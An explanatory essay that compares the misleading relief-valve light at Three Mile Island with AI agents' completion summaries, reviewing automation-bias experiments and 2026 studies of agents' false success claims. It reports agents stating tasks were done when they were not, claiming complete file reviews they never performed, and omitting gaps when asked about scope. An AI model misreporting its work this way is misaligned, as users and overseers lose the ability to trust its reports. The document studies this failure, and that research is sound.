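# Trust in AI agents' completion summaries compared with trust in indicator lights

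## What did the indicator light at Three Mile Island tell the operators?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using software tools, for example to edit files or operate a web browser. When it stops, it normally writes the user a completion summary, a message about what it did and whether the task is finished.

Some completion summaries are false. In one test in *GAUGE* (2026), a study of methods for grading customer-service agents, a simulated customer asked an agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple polyester v-neck in size S. The agent got 12 of its 13 tool calls right and wrote: "Both modifications have been completed successfully." The customer ended the conversation satisfied, although the agent had left one pending order unchanged. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) calls this false success, a mismatch between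 an agent's claim of completion and the actual state of the system.

Failures of this kind can be compared to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Operators took a control panel light to mean that a valve had closed. The valve was open, and cooling water drained out of the reactor through it for more than two hours. Like the customer with the T-shirts, the operators saw a sign of success but could not see the result directly. People may well trust a completion summary differently, though, because it is prose rather than a lamp that is either on or off.

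### What the light measured

The plant's second reactor, TMI-2, used water under high pressure to carry heat from the core to steam generators, which made steam for the turbine. The pressurizer, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top, kept the pressure in range. A pilot-operated relief valve, or PORV, sat on top of the pressurizer. If the pressure rose too far, the PORV opened and let steam and water escape through a drain pipe to a tank on the floor of the containment building. If the PORV stuck open, operators could shut the block valve, a backup between the PORV and the pressurizer.

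Electric power opened the PORV, and the valve should have closed when the power went off. The light went off with the power, whether the valve then closed, jammed halfway or did not move at all. The President's Commission, which investigated the accident, formally found that the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The light therefore indicated a command signal, the order sent to a device or program, and not the actual state, the condition the device or program is in. As long as the valve works, the two match, and nobody watching the panel can tell which one the light indicates.

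The light was less than a year old at the time of the accident. The same relief valve had failed open on March 29, 1978, almost a year before the accident, when the control room had no indication of the valve's position. *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, an entry in a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission file of events that could have led to worse ones, describes the earlier failure. Staff were testing the new reactor at practically zero power and had disconnected an alternate electrical supply for the test. An inverter module failed and blew its fuses, an instrument circuit lost power, and the valve opened. Emergency cooling came on when the pressure had fallen to 1,650 pounds per square inch. The operators did not realize that the valve was open. Four minutes into the event, the circuit regained power and the valve closed, so the operators never had to work out what was wrong.

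Two corrections followed. One changed the design so that the valve would close on a loss of power instead of opening, and the other added the indicator light. The light that misled the crew in 1979 was therefore originally a safety improvement, which was added because operators had been unable to see that a valve was open.

The indicator light at Three Mile Island showed whether the relief valve had power, not its position. Measuring position takes a sensor at the valve, while measuring power takes only a connection to an existing circuit. Because the valve was meant to close whenever it lost power, "no power" would imply "closed" if the valve was working. That may be why the substitution looked harmless, though the NRC entry gives no reason for choosing this kind of indicator. Regulators later required plants to indicate the position itself, a remedy the entry calls "relief valve position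 indication".

In software, too, a command can be issued without producing the intended result. *DevicesWorld* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work across several devices, found that agents failed to distinguish between an action they had issued, a screen that looked plausible, and a result that actually existed. Agents often confirmed that a file existed, or that a command had returned successfully, without opening the file to check its contents. A command's successful return is close to what the TMI-2 light showed.

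### Two hours and twenty-two minutes

The accident began outside the reactor at 36 seconds past 4:00 a.m., when the pumps that fed water to the steam generators began to shut down. TMI-2 was at 97 percent power. Less heat was now leaving the coolant, so it grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure climbed to 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. The PORV opened, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the fission. The remaining radioactive material still produced about 6 percent as much heat as before, so the core needed water to carry it away.

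Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped to 2,205 pounds per square inch and the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) should have closed. The indicator light showed that the power to the valve had gone off, and the operators assumed that the valve had shut. It had stuck open, and water and steam kept flowing out through it until 6:22 a.m.

In the first 100 minutes, the reactor's coolant system lost about 32,000 gallons of water, over a third of its capacity. Much of that escaped through the PORV. The rest left through the let-down system, piping the operators were using to drain water because they believed the reactor had too much.

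They believed this because of the water level in the pressurizer. They had been trained to keep that level within a certain range and never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely, because a system with no steam is hard to control and easy to damage. Forty-eight seconds into the accident, the level began to rise. At two minutes the pressure fell sharply, and two large emergency pumps started automatically and poured in about 1,000 gallons a minute. The level kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the panel, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he thought "we were soon going to have a solid system".

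A loss of 32,000 gallons in 100 minutes averages 320 gallons a minute. At full flow, the pumps could have replaced about three times that amount, but the single throttled pump could replace less than a third of it. If the crew had left the pumps running, the stuck valve would have been a minor inconvenience to Metropolitan Edison, the company that ran the plant.

Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and up into the pressurizer, so the water level there rose further while the reactor was emptying. By about 6:15 a.m., the water had dropped below the top of the core. Parts of the core reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more, according to later calculations, and as much as two-thirds of its 12-foot height may have been above the water.

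Who finally stopped the leak is still uncertain. Leland Rogers, the site representative of Babcock & Wilcox, the reactor's manufacturer, remembered asking on a conference call shortly after 6:00 whether the block valve was shut. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, did not know and sent someone to find out, and the answer came back that it was shut. Frederick testified once that a shift supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. In two of these three accounts, the prompt came from someone who had not spent the night in front of the panel. The crew did not restore the full flow of emergency water for almost another hour.

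### The evidence that the valve was open

The light was one sign among many, and most of the others pointed the opposite way.

The clearest sign that the pilot-operated relief valve (PORV) was open was the temperature of the drain pipe below it. Hot water and steam enter that pipe only when a valve above it is open or leaking. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as a sign of an open PORV, and another told operators to shut the block valve once the pipe reached 130°F. During the accident, the recorded temperature went as high as 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around 230°F and had two reasons for dismissing them. First, the pipe always ran hot because the PORV or a valve near it leaked a little. He later found a reading of about 198°F in the plant's logs and could recall readings just over 200°F. Second, the PORV had just opened, so he expected the pipe to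 take a while to cool.

Both reasons were sensible, but relying on them had serious consequences. Because of the leak, the plant had been running with the pipe far above 130°F before the accident, so a reading above the limits no longer stood out. A crew that followed that procedure would already have shut the block valve, and a stuck PORV could not then have drained anything. The second reason, leftover heat, made sense only if the valve had closed again. The light had led Zewe to believe it had, and that belief shaped how he read a separate instrument that could have corrected it.

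The pressure was falling while the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators knew this was strange. Kunder, who reached the plant at about 4:45 expecting an ordinary shutdown, said he had never seen the level so high with the pressure so low. The crew said they had not encountered this combination while running the plant or training on simulators. They should have recognized that the system was losing water from the falling pressure and a coolant temperature that stayed constant after the emergency pumps came on, but they relied on the level.

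At 4:11 an alarm signaled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building. Four minutes later a disc on the drain tank burst, as it was built to do under pressure. Someone in the auxiliary building telephoned to report more than six feet of water in the sump, and Frederick checked the figure on the control room computer, which confirmed it. He did not know where the water came from. Since it might be radioactive, he recommended switching off the sump pumps to keep it in the building, and both were off by about 4:39. He treated the water as a contamination problem and did not connect it with the valve.

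The operators misread other signs too. At 4:20 instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core, which meant there was steam where there should have been water. Temperature and pressure in the containment building rose, and the crew turned on the fans and cooling equipment. Shortly after 5:00 the four large pumps that circulated the coolant began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water. The operators feared the pumps would be damaged and had shut down all four by 5:41, which ended the forced flow of water through the core.

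### Two correct lights that nobody read

In the same first minute, the crew also missed two lights that were correct. When the main feedwater pumps stopped, three emergency pumps started in their place, and 14 seconds into the accident an operator noted that they were running. But they were delivering no water, because a closed valve blocked each of the two emergency lines. Each valve had a light on the panel showing that it was closed. A yellow maintenance tag hung over one of the lights, and nobody knows why the operators missed the other.

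Because the pumps were running, the operator assumed that the steam generators were getting water. This was the same inference as the one about the PORV, from a step that had happened to a result that had not, but this time lights on the panel showed that two feedwater valves were shut. The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes, and nobody noticed the lights for eight. Craig Faust, the other operator at the panel, then checked the feedwater lights one set at a time, found the two valves shut and opened them. Staff had closed the valves for a routine test two days earlier; most probably they never reopened them, or somebody closed them again by mistake. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it gave the crew a second problem while they were trying to understand the first.

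An accurate light for the PORV might therefore have gone unread too. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes. Faust said afterwards that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" because it was giving the crew no useful information. The panel wasn't much clearer on a quiet day. A shift supervisor told the President's Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit in the control room, and the commission's staff noted many instruments out of calibration and tags hanging across the panel.

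### Did the operators trust a wrong light?

The official findings partly support this short version of the story. The President's Commission wrote that the operators relied on the light, believed the PORV had closed, and "did not heed other indications". This fits what psychologists later named automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's report instead of looking for other evidence.

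The light correctly showed whether the valve had power. The mistake was to infer that the valve was shut because the power was off. The plant's engineers had in effect made that inference before the operators did, when they supplied a power light to make up for the missing position indicator.

The operators throttled the emergency pumps because of the pressurizer level and what their training had taught them about it, not because of the light. Throttling the pumps did more than anything else to turn a stuck valve into a damaged core, and the President's Commission called the training deficient. The light can fairly be blamed only for leading the operators to rule out the most likely leak within the first 15 seconds. As a result, when the level and pressure readings conflicted, they had no obvious reason to suspect a leak.

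*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) offers another reading, in which staff at Three Mile Island grew used to handling small anomalies with informal workarounds until these became standard practice. The leaking valve, the hot pipe and the permanently lit alarms all fit this reading. So does the trigger of the accident, which was probably water leaking into an air system that controlled valves in the feedwater line. The same thing had happened at least twice before. The paper is wrong to say the reactor had "years of minor anomalies", since the NRC entry for March 1978 shows that TMI-2 was new then, about a year before the accident. Within that year, the crew had learned to ignore a reading that their own procedures treated as an emergency.

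The light's accuracy matters for the comparison with AI agents because a completion summary can mislead in the same way, and also in a way that the light could not. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case of the first kind. An agent merged some code changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch of the project (a separate line of its code) and reported "Done." As with the TMI-2 light, the steps behind the report had succeeded. But the pull request, the proposal to add the changes to the project, followed a different branch, so the work never arrived where the user had asked for it.

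The other sort appears in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of failures that users described. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. That summary was false about the agent's own actions. A working lamp cannot be wrong in this way, because it lights only when current flows through it. An operator who knew how the PORV light was wired could have worked out exactly how far to trust it. A user has no comparable way to judge a completion summary, because a claim the agent has checked looks the same as one it hasn't.

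### Davis-Besse, eighteen months earlier

In September 1977, the PORV had already stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. As at Three Mile Island, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency water. After about twenty minutes they realized that the valve was stuck open, so they closed the block valve, and the reactor was not seriously damaged.

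A member of that crew later wrote about it in Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. When he heard how the Three Mile Island accident had begun, he recognized it as something that had happened to him, and he kept asking himself, "Why didn't they know?"

Davis-Besse suggests that the light was not the only cause, since a second crew with similar training made the same error about the water level. It also suggests that the TMI-2 crew could have found the open valve sooner, because someone at Davis-Besse found one using the other instruments. Two accidents are not enough to show how much of the gap between 20 and 142 minutes came from the light. Davis-Besse was also running at only 9 percent power, so its crew had far less heat to deal with. The crew in the March 1978 event had no light to mislead them and still did not realize that the valve was open, but the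 power came back after four minutes, too soon to show how long they would have taken.

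## Why do people accept automated reports without checking them?

Experiments can show more clearly than the accidents at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse how much an automated report changes what people do. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have made automated systems fail at chosen moments in simulated cockpits and control rooms to see whether participants notice. The same screen also shows accurate instruments, so participants can check the system.

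### Complacency, automation bias and calibrated trust

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A ship's officer is probably complacent if he goes a whole night without checking the satellite position against a lighthouse he can see from the bridge.

*Automation Bias* (1998), a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the bias as using a machine's cues as a shortcut in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing". A pharmacist shows this bias by handing over a drug because the software raised no warning, without reading the list of the patient's other medicines.

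Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, such as when a pilot overlooks falling oil pressure while the warning display stays blank. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong report or wrong advice, such as by shutting down a healthy engine when the display falsely shows a fire. The Three Mile Island crew made something like both errors when they read the relief valve light, because the unlit lamp did not alert them to a problem and they took it to mean that the valve had shut.

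Trusting automation is often sensible. Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. A driver has calibrated trust in her navigation system if she follows it across an unfamiliar city but reads the signs at roadworks, where the map may be out of date. A driver who rechecks every instruction trusts it too little and gets little benefit from it.

### Why attention drifts away from a reliable system

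In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunctions the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

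After about 20 minutes, people using an automated routine whose reliability stayed constant were catching substantially fewer of its failures than people using one whose reliability alternated. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so consistency seems to have mattered as well as good performance.

The researchers also had people do the monitoring task alone, without the steering and fuel tasks, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Evidently they were able to recognize failures but missed them when they had other work to do.

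*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of such experiments, also explains the problem mainly in terms of attention. People have limited attention, so when they have manual tasks to do alongside an automated one, they shift their attention to the manual tasks and away from the machine, which appears to be working. Each check that finds nothing wrong makes the next one seem less worthwhile. People who check less often also see fewer failures, so the machine can seem to be improving when they are only checking it less.

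This cycle breaks when the person notices a failure. That would explain why the alternating routine kept people alert, since it failed often enough in its bad periods for them to notice.

Researchers had mostly studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap, because someone who accepts a diagnosis without looking at the gauges has withdrawn attention in much the same way as someone who stops watching an autopilot. On this account, people can accept a machine's report unchecked just because something else seems more urgent, even if they don't believe the machine is always right.

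### Students with a computer aid and without one

In 1999, Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, published an experiment with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) called it the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

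Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or when a gauge moved into a red zone. If they didn't respond, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 such events.

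Half the students had an automated aid, which announced events in a corner of the screen and recommended a response. Skitka's team told them that the aid could miss events and give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid was right about 88 events, missed six, and gave a false instruction on another six. The other students had only the gauges and the map.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
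|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| False instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (received none) |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid announced correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it did not announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. Skitka counted any button press, even a wrong one, as noticing, so the gap reflects whether students noticed the event, not whether they knew how to respond.

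Students with an automated aid followed 65 percent of its false instructions, although a gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them. Only one student resisted all six false instructions, and 23 percent followed every one. The experiment can't show how much of this the automation caused, because students without an aid had no instructions to follow.

The aid still helped on balance. Students who had it scored almost exactly 88, the score a student would have earned by obeying every instruction and never looking at a gauge. The average student who watched the gauges without the aid scored lower.

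The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, but on average they guessed 81 percent. They guessed a similar figure for the accuracy of its instructions, which was actually 94 percent as well. Yet they followed about two out of three false instructions. A researcher who relied on a questionnaire about trust would have thought they were wary of the aid.

The students' sense of who was responsible predicted their behavior better. Those who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map followed more false instructions (a correlation of 0.66) and missed more unannounced events (0.44). In Skitka's table, students who estimated that the aid gave more false instructions also made fewer errors, as calibrated trust would predict, but her text describes the opposite relation, so this finding is hard to rely on.

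In another experiment in the NASA report, working with a partner, training and a prompt to verify made no significant difference to how many unannounced events students missed. The 144 students worked either alone or in pairs on the same kind of task. Some learned that they could check the aid's instructions, some that they must, and some also heard about the errors people tend to make with such aids. For half of them, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events.

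Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in the *International Journal of Aviation Psychology* that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that pairs did no better than people working alone on either. This qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias. The difference makes sense, since a person given a false instruction has something to check and a moment at which to check it, but nothing reminds them to look when the aid is silent.

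### Pilots and a fire that was not there

Undergraduates working for course credit have little at stake, so Mosier and Skitka's group also tested professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots were preparing, the researchers reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. During one flight, the system that shows engine readings and crew alerts displayed a false warning of an engine fire.

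In one study, virtually all the pilots who saw a message indicating an engine fire shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Some of the pilots apparently did not know that they had broken it. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, described how pilots in this study and a later one "remembered" several indicators confirming the fire and gave them as their reason for shutting the engine down. None of those indicators had shown a fire. Mosier called this phantom memory and attributed it to a tendency to see what one expects to see. The pilots could also have filled in the missing evidence later, when they had to justify what they had done. In either case, people's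 own accounts of whether they checked are unreliable.

The false fire alone does not show what pilots would have done without automation. Aviation Today mentioned a separate experiment that compared equipment. In that experiment, 25 percent of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 percent of crews whose equipment sensed the engine's condition automatically.

Pilots who reported feeling more personally accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. They may simply have been more careful people, so this does not prove that making someone accountable would have the same effect. Experience did not protect pilots from these errors, and Mosier thought it could make errors more likely by strengthening a pilot's expectations.

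In a 2007 experiment by Mosier and others, pilots who had to reach a diagnosis quickly searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and were less accurate. When pilots met conflicting information, they generally took longer, looked at more information and double-checked more.

### Looking at the right instrument and missing what it shows

Skitka's error counts don't show what evidence a student had looked at before following the aid. Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin built tasks that could show this. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, in which faults such as a valve stuck open could occur in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. An automated aid raised an alarm, gave a diagnosis and suggested a repair.

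In the version of the task that Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the readings were hidden, and a mouse click uncovered one for ten seconds. Confirming most diagnoses took two to four particular readings. A researcher could therefore compare the readings a person had opened with those the diagnosis required.

In the 2008 study by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey, 21 percent of participants followed an automated aid when its diagnosis was wrong, compared with 75 percent in a companion study from the same year. The rates differed this much even though both studies came from one laboratory and used one kind of task, which is a good reason not to quote any single figure as the rate of automation bias.

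In both studies, most participants who followed the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed, and only a minority of those who had opened them all followed it. Participants who had seen the aid fail, for example in training, checked more than those who had not. In the 2012 experiments, too, a failure affected people more than a run of correct diagnoses did. Both results fit the attentional account, in which people check less over time until they see a failure, and then check more.

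A few people uncovered every reading and still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Manzey and colleagues gave two explanations. Some people notice the contradiction and discount it, as the shift supervisor at Three Mile Island did when he attributed the hot drain pipe to an old leak. Others look at the number but pay too little attention to notice that it contradicts the diagnosis.

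People can look at a familiar display without seeing an error because they rarely work out what each value means. They check whether it looks the way they expect, and a wrong value can look right. Mosier gave the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg in January 1992. The pilots apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees and entered −33. The autopilot was in a different mode, in which −33 meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, and the aircraft came down at almost exactly that rate. The two settings looked very similar, so a pilot who glanced at the panel to check would have seen roughly what he expected.

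A count of clicks or glances can overstate how much people verified, because it shows what information was displayed or looked at, not whether anyone compared it with the automated report.

How far people rely on an aid may also depend on how much it does for them, but the findings conflict. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder (2001) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. One version identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. When the information was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the version that made recommendations. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect when they compared three aids, the most advanced of which carried out the repair itself once the person approved it. In an older experiment with a similar task, people spent more time checking the aid that acted by itself, but they had a fixed time to veto its action,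 so the two groups were under different time pressure.

### When checking less is the better choice

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures. Someone monitoring several things has to divide their attention, and should rarely check a source that rarely changes or fails. Even if they divide their attention perfectly, they will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable machine fails. Researchers therefore can't call someone complacent without knowing how often that person should have checked.

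A simple calculation makes the argument concrete. Suppose each look costs *c* in neglected work, failures occur at an average rate of λ per hour, and an unnoticed failure costs *L* for every hour it lasts. Someone who looks every *T* hours pays *c*/*T* per hour for looking. A failure waits *T*/2 on average before the next look, so failures cost about λ*LT*/2 per hour. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c* / λ*L*).

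If a person loses 1 point for each check and 20 points for each hour a failure goes unnoticed, and the machine fails once every ten hours, the best plan is to check once an hour. If the machine fails only once every 40 hours, the best plan is to check every two hours. An ideal monitor therefore checks a more reliable machine less often, as the supposedly complacent people in the experiments did.

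Failures that correct themselves are especially easy to miss, even for a careful person. In Skitka's task, a gauge stayed in the red zone for only ten seconds. A student who checked it every 30 seconds would have caught it there one time in three, even if that was a sensible interval.

The scores in Skitka's experiment give the objection some support, since following the aid blindly scored higher than working carefully without it. About 6 percent of the aid's instructions were false, so checking every instruction would have been worthwhile only if the harm from following a false one was more than about 16 times the burden of a check. Nobody had told the students how much either mattered. But if the students with the aid had shifted their attention to where it did more good, they should have steered better than the students without it, and they did not. This suggests that they weren't using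 their attention more efficiently, but doesn't prove it, because a sample of 80 could have missed a modest improvement.

Moray and Inagaki argue that people are complacent only if they check a system less often than they should. To test for complacency, a study therefore has to record where people look and how often. It also has to establish how often they should look, given how often the system fails, how much harm a failure does and what else they have to do. The 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues compared how many failures people caught. It showed that they caught fewer when the automation's reliability stayed constant, but not that they looked less often than they should have.

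The Berlin experiments come closer, because the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis set a standard that doesn't depend on the researcher's opinion. A person who opens fewer readings cannot know that the diagnosis is right. One could still argue that full confirmation was not always worth the effort.

That argument is weakest for the pilots. They could check the other fire indicators at a glance, and shutting down a healthy engine is a serious step. The pilots themselves also wrote that one message was not enough.

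### From gauges to AI systems

The same errors appear with AI aids that give a single answer. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms. Less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the advice.

It is less certain how well the older findings describe people who use AI agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, reviewed several decades of automation research and argued that its findings apply fully to agents. An agent's user has to pursue a goal, approve the agent's actions and judge its results, often faster than a person can read them. People in the 1993 experiment stopped catching failures when their attention was divided in this way. Users who face repeated approval requests may also stop paying attention to what they are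 approving, which the paper calls "approval fatigue". However, the paper argues for a position, and part of its evidence about agents comes from users' own accounts of losing concentration. Given what the pilots misremembered, such accounts are better evidence of how supervision feels than of how often people check.

Mitchell and colleagues also took up Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more a system does, the less its operators practice the skills they would need to take over from it. Short experiments cannot capture this effect. Skitka's students spent a little over an hour at their task, so the experiment could show lapses of attention but not the loss of a skill over years.

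The largest difference may be the evidence available to the person checking. Skitka's students had gauges they knew were accurate, and a glance would have settled any doubt. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that AI-written text and code often have no single correct answer to compare them with. Checking then takes more effort, which by Moray and Inagaki's reasoning would justify doing it less often, even though a missed error may be just as harmful.

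Trust in AI agents is also harder to calibrate. Skitka's aid failed at a fixed rate, regardless of how difficult an event was. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of leading AI systems as "jagged", because they excel at some difficult tasks and fail at others that seem simpler. A user who has watched a system do something hard may reasonably but wrongly expect it to manage something easy. Uneven reliability kept people alert in the 1993 experiment, but they could see the failures there. A user who accepts a false report of success may never learn that the task failed.

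## How often are agents' claims of success false, and how much is "done" worth as evidence?

Published rates of false completion summaries range from under 5 percent to over 80 percent. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted and what they divided it by.

Suppose a user asks an agent to review ten files and fix a bug. The agent opens seven files, changes one line, and reports that it reviewed all ten and fixed the bug. If the bug is still there, the summary is a false success, but someone has to run the program to find out. The claim about the ten files is overclaiming, which means reporting work that the log of the agent's actions shows it did not do. Anyone can detect this by reading the log, without knowing whether the bug is fixed.

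Overclaiming and false success can each occur without the other. If the changed line happens to fix the bug, the agent has overclaimed but the task has succeeded. If the agent had instead opened all ten files and written a fix that passed its tests but failed in use, its summary would have been a false success without overclaiming.

Some researchers count a broader class of unfaithful claims, which are statements about the work that are false or go further than the record supports. These include both faults above, as well as a wrong file count or an invented cause for the bug.

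The rate of false success claims depends as much on which tasks are counted as on how a false claim is defined. In one set of tests, agents falsely claimed success on 36 percent of the tasks they failed, or 6 percent of all the tasks they attempted.

### Claims compared with the state of the system

Those two percentages come from the counts in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, in which Laksh Advani of the University of Colorado analyzed 9,876 recorded runs of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The agents ran on eight families of models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and served simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecom company. After each run, a program compared the final state of the company's system with what the task required, so an agent could not pass just by claiming success.

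The agents failed 1,730 tasks. Advani sorted the closing messages from those runs by searching for set phrases, such as "has been processed" for a claim of success and "I cannot" for an honest admission. Of these messages, 616 were classed as false claims of success and 753 as admissions. The other 361 matched both lists of phrases or neither, so the true number of false claims could be higher than 616. In a manual check of 200 messages that matched only one list, the manual and automatic labels agreed 91.5 percent of the time.

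False claims of success made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in the shop tasks, but only 3 percent, or 15 cases, in the telecom tasks. In the airline and shop tasks, only the agent could change the system. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could change it too and could see whether a repair had worked. Advani suggested that false claims made up a smaller share of telecom failures because the customer could check them. This is only a hypothesis, because the telecom tasks differed from the others in other ways too, and no second set of tasks gave the customer the same powers.

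The rate of false claims also varied widely by model. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 percent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 percent. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but when it falsely claimed success, it tended to use that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, not to check whether it had.

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps for email, shopping, music and payments. The agent ends its work by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. In 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs where the agent declared a result (75.8 percent), it declared success. That is higher than the rate in any tau2-bench domain, but the models were much older: GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder. The figure also excludes runs in which the agent stopped without declaring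 a result.

Advani had to leave out two of AppWorld's four agent designs because agents of those designs wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail". A user could learn from such a message only that the agent had reached the end of its procedure. Similarly, the indicator light at Three Mile Island showed only that the relief valve had been signalled to close, not whether it had closed.

### Claims compared with the agent's own record

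To measure overclaiming, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that an agent could finish but might not. Each task required the agent to review a collection of files. In one, the agent turned a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and in another it vetted a set of mathematical proofs. The other three were code reviews, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files in each task fitted within the amount of text each model could take in at once, and all the tools worked. The instructions also asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review.

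Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, leaving 1,140 runs. The commercial models ran in their makers' own software, as they would for a paying user.

The researchers counted a file as touched if a single line found only in that file appeared anywhere in the agent's tool results. Even by this lenient standard, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9 percent. Another AI model then compared each final report with the list of untouched files:

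| What the report conveyed | Runs | Share of the 774 incomplete reviews |
|---|---|---|
| It claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| It did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| It admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't mention that the review was incomplete. The reports were misleading for 80.4 percent of incomplete reviews, ranging from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Only the 409 explicit claims of a complete review are overclaiming in the strict sense, because an agent that doesn't mention a gap has made no false statement. That omission is still hard to excuse when the user has asked about scope.

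Agents touched every file in 366 runs, while 409 reports from other runs falsely claimed a complete review. Even if all 366 reports from the complete runs also made that claim, a reader would have been right slightly more often by assuming it was false.

To test whether the agents had skipped only unimportant files, the researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. Agents reported a defect 83 percent of the time when they had read all the lines needed to see it, and 2 percent of the time when they had not. Agents that touched every file missed 32 percent of the defects, while those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but their users knew that the review was unfinished.

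When agents left a review unfinished, those that had done more of it did not report more accurately. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the use of subagents, helper agents that take on part of a job. Agents with subagents covered every file more often, but when they fell short, 83 to 100 percent of their reports were misleading, depending on the model. Stronger models in the Claude and GPT families also did not give misleading reports of incomplete reviews less often than weaker ones.

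The 80.4 percent rate applies to long, tedious reviews. Smyth and colleagues made their collections large and scattered the evidence for each defect across files, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler collections. They used only five tasks, and the results varied strongly among them. They developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which might have biased the test against that model, but Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports.

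### Unfaithful claims in real work

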